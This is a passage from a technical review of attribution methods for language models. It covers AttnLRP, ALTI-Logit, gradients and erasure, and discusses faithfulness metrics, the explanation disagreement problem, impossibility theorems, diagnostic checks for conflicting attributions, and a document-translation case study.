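Jantsch and colleagues come closest to comparing the LRP variants at a larger scale. Their method traces an output embedding backwards through a frozen model, and the user chooses how to split credit between content (value vectors and the ungated part of the MLPs) and control (queries, keys and gates). If all the credit goes to content, the method divides it as fixed-attention LRP does. The default is an even split, as in AttnLRP. On a set of factual prompts, token scores were most accurate when 50% to 70% of the credit went to content. This agrees with AttnLRP's lead on Llama and suggests that giving control some of the credit matters more than the exact split.

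Their accuracy measure doesn't need a known deciding word. It is the probability of the right answer when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept, minus the probability when only those tokens are removed. Tokens are removed by zeroing their embeddings. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with questions about a passage, the default method scored 74.8, Integrated Gradients 61.6 and Gradient×Input 29.2. The plain gradient scored −3.3, below the 1.8 of a random order, which is similar to its failure on the smaller Llama models. Averaging the attention weights at the last position scored 72.4, so the default method added little on this task. It added far more on film reviews, where it scored 30.2 and the next best method 11.9. The researchers report the same ordering on other models, including one with 32 billion parameters, but their baselines didn't include LRP or ALTI-Logit.

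Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to mistakes that models make on standard benchmarks for mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as agents. They compared the first wrong token in a response with a foil, a token that would have put the model back on a correct path. This setting is much harder than agreement, because the agent prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens and only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a clean pair of tokens. The models had fewer than 8 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen3 family. The team chose AttnLRP because it had proved faithful in earlier tests, and their main experiments use it alone, so they don't rank it against other methods. They found the attributions informative for some failures and unhelpful for others.

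*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) included AttnLRP in a test on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but scored attention heads and MLP blocks instead of words. The test keeps the outputs of the highest-scored components, replaces the rest with outputs from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference remains. The paper's own method, which learns its scores by training on this kind of replacement, did best. AttnLRP's ranking of components resembled those of the stronger methods, including one that replaces each component in turn. The weaker gradient-based methods ranked attention heads much as the stronger methods did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. How gradient-based methods treat MLPs may therefore matter more than how they treat attention, although most of the debate has been about attention.

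The choice of metric can also change which method scores best on larger models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. It found that the test keeps more words for methods with higher average attribution scores, which can make those methods look better for that reason alone. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.25, and another gives them the square roots, 0.9 and 0.5. Both rank the words identically, but the test keeps 53% of the words on average for the first method and 70% for the second. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power that makes the averages equal, which removes the difference between these two methods.

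With this correction, they compared attention-based, gradient-based and perturbation-based methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on the test that removes the important words and measures how much the prediction weakens. On the test that keeps those words and measures how much of the prediction remains, no method was consistently best.

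## How to read attributions that conflict

Ferrando and colleagues compare attribution methods on GPT-2 Small's choice of "has" after the prompt "A report about the Impressionists". ALTI-Logit attributes the choice to the subject, "report", while gradient norm, Gradient×Input and erasure (leave-one-out with the word deleted) miss the subject and disagree with one another. The four methods measure different things, so a low score for "report" can be correct for what one of them measures even if GPT-2 relied on the word.

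ALTI-Logit's high score for "report" means that much of attention's contribution to the logit difference came from vectors containing that word. The score excludes the MLP blocks at the last position and any effect the word has on the attention weights.

A low gradient norm means a slight change to the embedding of "report" would hardly change the logit difference. That can be true even of a word the model depends on, since a clearly singular noun may still be clearly singular after a slight change to its embedding. The norm also has no sign, so it can't show which verb a word favoured. Gradient×Input is the first of the four to set aside, because normalisation breaks the link between its scores and the logit.

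Erasing "report" leaves GPT-2 with the string "A about the Impressionists". "A" still signals a singular, so the model may go on preferring "has", in which case "report" gets a low score even though the model used it. Deleting the word also changes the position vector of every later word. Deleting "A" disrupts the input more, because "report" becomes the first token and may take over as the attention sink. A large erasure score for "A" could come from that change and have little to do with its being singular.

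Comparing GPT-2's logit difference on "The report about the Impressionists" and "The reports about the Impressionists" directly tests whether the model uses the subject's number. "The" doesn't indicate number, so if the difference changes from positive to negative, the noun's number decided the verb. Comparing "A report" with "The report" then shows how much "A" adds. These three runs don't depend on any rule for dividing credit, but they also don't show which layers or heads were responsible. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) tests which heads matter for verb agreement in several languages. It changes the subject, replaces the outputs of attention heads with those from the original prompt, and measures how far each replacement restores the original preference between verb forms. If the heads that restore it are also the ones through which ALTI-Logit credits "report", that is good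 evidence for the ALTI-Logit scores.

### Measuring disagreement, and how people resolve it

Two sets of scores can agree in one respect and conflict in another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement. Twenty-one said they had often run into one. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons.

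Suppose two methods produce these scores for "has" over "have" (the numbers are invented):

| | "A" | "report" | "about" | "the" | "Impressionists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Method 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both sets sum to 2.1. With the top two tokens for the measures that need a cut-off, the six results are:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
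|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two that both methods have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same place | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, in the same place and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the full rankings | 1 or 0.3 |
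| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of tokens in the same order | 1 or 0.6 |

The top two tokens are those with the largest absolute scores. The last two measures have two possible results because a user can rank the tokens by absolute size or by signed score. By absolute size, the two rankings are identical. By signed score, "Impressionists" comes last for Method 1 and second for Method 2. If $d_i$ is the difference between a token's two ranks and $n$ the number of tokens, Spearman's correlation is

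$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times14}{5\times24}=0.3 .$$

These methods pick the same top tokens but disagree about whether "Impressionists" pushed the model towards "has" or "have", so reporting only the overlap of the top tokens would misleadingly show perfect agreement.

Rank agreement is a very strict measure. Suppose two methods order every word of a prompt identically, but one also puts the opening marker first. Every word in that ranking moves down one place, so rank agreement falls to 0, while feature agreement among the top 11 tokens is still 0.91. This strictness affects how to read the text results of Krishna and colleagues. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention, to sort news sentences by topic and compared six methods on its predictions, using the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most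 pairs of methods, but two random orders of 44 words would average only about 0.02. Feature agreement between the gradient and Gradient×Input was 0.61, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

Knowing which methods agreed is more informative than knowing how much they disagreed overall. On a network that predicts a risk score for criminal defendants from seven features, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. We would expect this if the disagreement came largely from the methods measuring different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the other two multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline.

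Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations from this network to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. The participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. They used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide in 86% of responses. They chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A method's general reputation is poor evidence for whether to rely on its explanation of a particular prediction, and so is a benchmark ranking that changes between GPT-2 and Llama.

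*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This makes the explanations easier for readers to use. But training for agreement changes the model, and the resulting agreement doesn't show that either method is right. The approach also doesn't help someone studying an existing language model.

### Why no single test decides

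The subject-verb benchmarks may mark a word that the model didn't use. A program that ignored the language model and gave the highest score to the subject found by the parser would also get a perfect MRR of 1 on them. A high MRR is therefore evidence about the model only if we already have reason to believe that the model follows the grammar. We can test this one prompt at a time by replacing a singular subject with a plural one.

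Tests that remove words depend on how the model behaves with damaged text. Krishna and colleagues mention Remove and Retrain, which retrains the model without the features that an explanation ranked highest, so the new model has seen such inputs. However, it can learn to rely on the remaining words, so its accuracy shows whether those words are enough for the task, not which words the original model used. Most users also can't retrain a large language model for each attribution method.

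The test that Huang and Chan corrected, which preserves more of the text for methods with higher average scores, shows how badly such tests can mislead. Before the correction, it gave these results on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Scores from | Words kept | How well they preserved the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
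| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |

Random numbers beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own method. When every method keeps the same expected number of words, random numbers instead have the lowest average on this test for both models in the main comparison. But on the companion test, which removes the important words, they still beat at least two established methods on each model. Controlling the amount of text therefore removes one unfair advantage but doesn't make the test reliable.

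The result also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention weights after each removal. Huang and Chan let it do so in their main experiments, but they also ran a version that reuses the weights from the original text, so that removing a word takes away its content but not its effect on attention. On Llama, Grad-ELLM came first of nine on the removal test with recomputed weights and seventh with reused weights. The version with reused weights suits users who care about a word's content, while the version with recomputed weights suits those who want to know what would happen without the word.

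### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the best-known theoretical result in this area, that attribution methods can do no better than guessing, but only for methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the property described earlier for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline can be an average over many inputs. Linearity, as the paper defines it, concerns models whose features don't interact, so that the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Each feature must then get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

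For a single baseline $x'$, these two properties fix the score of every feature in such a model:

$$R_j=f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j).$$

The score depends only on the values of $f_j$ at the baseline and the input. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 gets a score of 1, and so does a function that rises to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. At the input, the first function is rising and the second is falling, so a user cannot tell from the score whether increasing the feature would increase the output.

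The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and guesses between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". If the class of possible models is rich enough, then in the worst case

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is the chance of recognising a model that fits the first description and sensitivity the chance of recognising one that fits the second. A coin toss that ignores the score does equally well.

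Because a worst case over all possible models may not resemble a trained model, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple family of functions, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random. They prove that the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with networks trained on real data, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) were close to random guessing when used to infer whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients did better on some simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

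Only one of the methods in this comparison meets the theorem's conditions:

| Method | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes, it is complete and linear |
| Gradient and gradient norm | No, the scores have no fixed total |
| Gradient×Input | No, the scores have no fixed total |
| Fixed-attention LRP | No, biases can absorb relevance |
| AttnLRP | No, the softmax can also absorb relevance |
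| ALTI-Logit | No, the word scores leave out the MLP terms |

Bilodeau and colleagues say that their impossibility results cover Integrated Gradients. They also prove that the gradient correctly answers questions about sensitivity to small enough changes. The other rows follow from applying their definitions. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0,x-1)$ outputs 2 at $x=3$ and 0 at the baseline $x=0$, so a complete method must give $x$ a score of 2. But LRP gives $x$ a score of 3 and the bias a score of −1.

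Llama is a borderline case for the theorem. It has no biases, so its logit would be zero if every embedding were zero, which makes its fixed-attention scores complete for that baseline. But the theorem assumes that a method's scores depend only on the function the model computes, and LRP scores can also depend on how the network computes that function.

A method can be unreliable even if the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose a word has content 4 and an attention weight of 0.5, so a head adds 2 to the logit. Fixed-attention LRP and ALTI-Logit both give the word a score of 2. In one model, the weight stays at 0.5 whatever the content, so raising the content to 4.1 raises the head's output to 2.05. In another, each unit of extra content lowers the weight by 0.25, so the same change lowers the output to about 1.95. Both methods give the word the same score in both models because they treat the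 attention weight as fixed and ignore how it responds to the content.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The result concerns disagreement between models. If "A" and "report" both signal a singular verb, two equally accurate models may rely on different words, and no single ranking can be faithful to both. This is a reason not to carry an attribution over from one model to another, but it can't settle which of two methods is right about the same model, such as GPT-2.

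Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. This takes little compute for a language model with a short prompt. Attributions can still help in choosing which words in the prompt to change.

### From a pattern to a check

The way methods conflict often suggests a cause, and for most causes there is a test. In these tests, replacing a word with a similar one is usually better than deleting it, because the prompt stays natural.

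| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP alone gives a word a high score | The word steers attention, or the softmax rule has exaggerated its effect | Replace the word, first with attention frozen at its original weights and then with attention free |
| LRP and ALTI-Logit give a word opposite signs | Opposing parts cancelled in an earlier layer, and ALTI's shares have no sign | Replace the word with its opposite in number and see which way the logit difference moves |
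| The first token has a large share | An attention sink, a real constant preference, or shares that accumulated in the mixing matrix | Compute the Logit explanation, which does without the mixing matrix, and compare the token's sign on singular and plural predictions |
| ALTI-Logit leaves a large share in the MLP blocks | Neurons at the last position turned evidence from the words into logits | Find the largest neurons and see whether their activations change when a word does |
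| Only the gradient-based scores differ | Saturation, normalisation or noise | Replace the word, or run Integrated Gradients and check its total |
| Only leave-one-out gives a word a low score | Another word carries the same information | Change both words together |
| LRP scores are far larger than the logit difference | Large parts cancel, or biases have negative relevance | Add up the relevance of the biases and compare the scores with the effect of replacing each word |

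The earlier experiment with stored attention weights can test for steering, here by changing "report" to "reports". Suppose the logit difference for "has" is 3 with "report" and −1 with "reports". If the prompt with "reports" gives 1 when it reuses the attention weights from "report", the change in content accounts for 2 of the 4 points. The other 2 appear only when attention can adjust, so the word's steering matters, which is a reason for AttnLRP's score to differ from those of the fixed-attention methods. If the run with reused weights also gave −1, steering would have added nothing to the content effect. If only AttnLRP scored the word highly in that case, the high score would seem to come from its softmax rule.

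Opposite signs are easier to interpret. When "cabinets" scored −2 under fixed-attention LRP and +1.6 under ALTI-Logit, only LRP's sign reflected which verb the word favoured. LRP's sign is therefore the better guess about which verb a word favours, before any test. Replacing the word can still contradict that guess, because the new word may also change the attention.

When only the gradient-based scores differ from the others, there is some evidence for trusting LRP instead. Tan and colleagues compared AttnLRP, fixed-attention LRP and plain gradients on 60 randomly chosen language model failures. They perturbed the inputs that each method identified, which fixed all 60 failures with either form of LRP and about 58 with gradients. That difference is small, but the gradient scores were also more diffuse, which makes them less useful for finding the part of a long prompt that caused the error.

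Some conflicts remain after the checks. If replacing "report" changes the logit difference by 4 and replacing "A" changes it by 1, the noun matters more to this choice of verb, but the replacements don't determine whether its contribution is 2.4 or 6. That number depends on a rule for dividing credit, so a report on the model should include the rule along with the score.

### When agreement is weak evidence

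If ALTI-Logit and fixed-attention LRP both rank "report" first, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors constant, so both can be wrong in the same way when a prediction depends on changes in either. In the one-layer example with tokens a and b, they gave identical scores and ranked a first, although masking a raised the output.

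Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when their errors share a cause. Suppose each method puts the wrong word first in 20% of prompts, and that when both are wrong they pick the same wrong word. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong word in 4% of prompts and on the right one in 64%, so a word they agreed on would be wrong about 6% of the time. If half of each method's errors came from the constants they share and always occurred together, while the rest were independent, a word they agreed on would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one method alone. These figures are only illustrative, because the real error rates are unknown.

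The methods differ in how they trace mixed vectors back to words and in how they treat the MLP blocks at the last position, so if they agree, neither difference changed the top word on this prompt. AttnLRP is slightly more independent because it lets relevance pass through the attention weights, though it also holds the divisors constant. Gradients and word replacement hold nothing constant. Agreement between ALTI-Logit and word replacement is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among several methods that share the same approximations.

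### ALTI-Logit and erasure in a translation study

In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) examined whether language models that translate documents use the relevant earlier text. For example, English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun may be in a previous sentence. Citing Krishna and colleagues' finding that explanation methods often disagree, they scored the input with both ALTI-Logit and erasure.

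They had five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, produce the correct translation up to the pronoun, for 2,000 examples with two earlier sentence pairs as context. For each method they then computed the share of all attribution that went to the antecedent:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{sum of scores on the antecedent}}{\text{sum of scores on all tokens}}\times100\% .$$

The formula requires non-negative scores. ALTI-Logit and erasure can both give negative scores, so the share depends on how the user handles them.

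The two methods agreed on the main comparison, with both giving the antecedent its lowest share in EuroLLM-9B-Instruct and TowerInstruct 7B, the two of the five models that translated best. Mohammed and Niculae concluded that translation models need training that directs them to the relevant context. They reported no striking differences or clear patterns among the language models, and suggested that the models' similar architectures might be the reason.

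Erasure doesn't hold attention or normalisation constant, so this agreement is better evidence than agreement between ALTI-Logit and fixed-attention LRP would be. But another experiment in the same paper gives conflicting evidence. Mohammed and Niculae replaced each antecedent with a word of a different gender and measured how often the models still generated the right pronoun. A model that ignores the antecedent should be unaffected. By this measure, EuroLLM depended on the antecedent the most, although it had one of the lowest attribution shares. Its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 21.8% in German and from 36.7% to 25.4% in French, the largest drops of any model they tested in both languages.

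The two experiments are not an exact match, since the replacement test used five earlier sentence pairs and let the models write their own translations. The attribution share also measures more than the choice of gender. It divides up the score of the correct pronoun, and much of that score may come from words that require a pronoun of any kind, just as "from" required a verb in "-ing" before "barking". Explaining the logit difference between "er" and "sie" would remove the part of the score that both pronouns share. On their own, the low shares show that the antecedent contributed little to the pronoun's total score, but not how much it affected the choice of gender.
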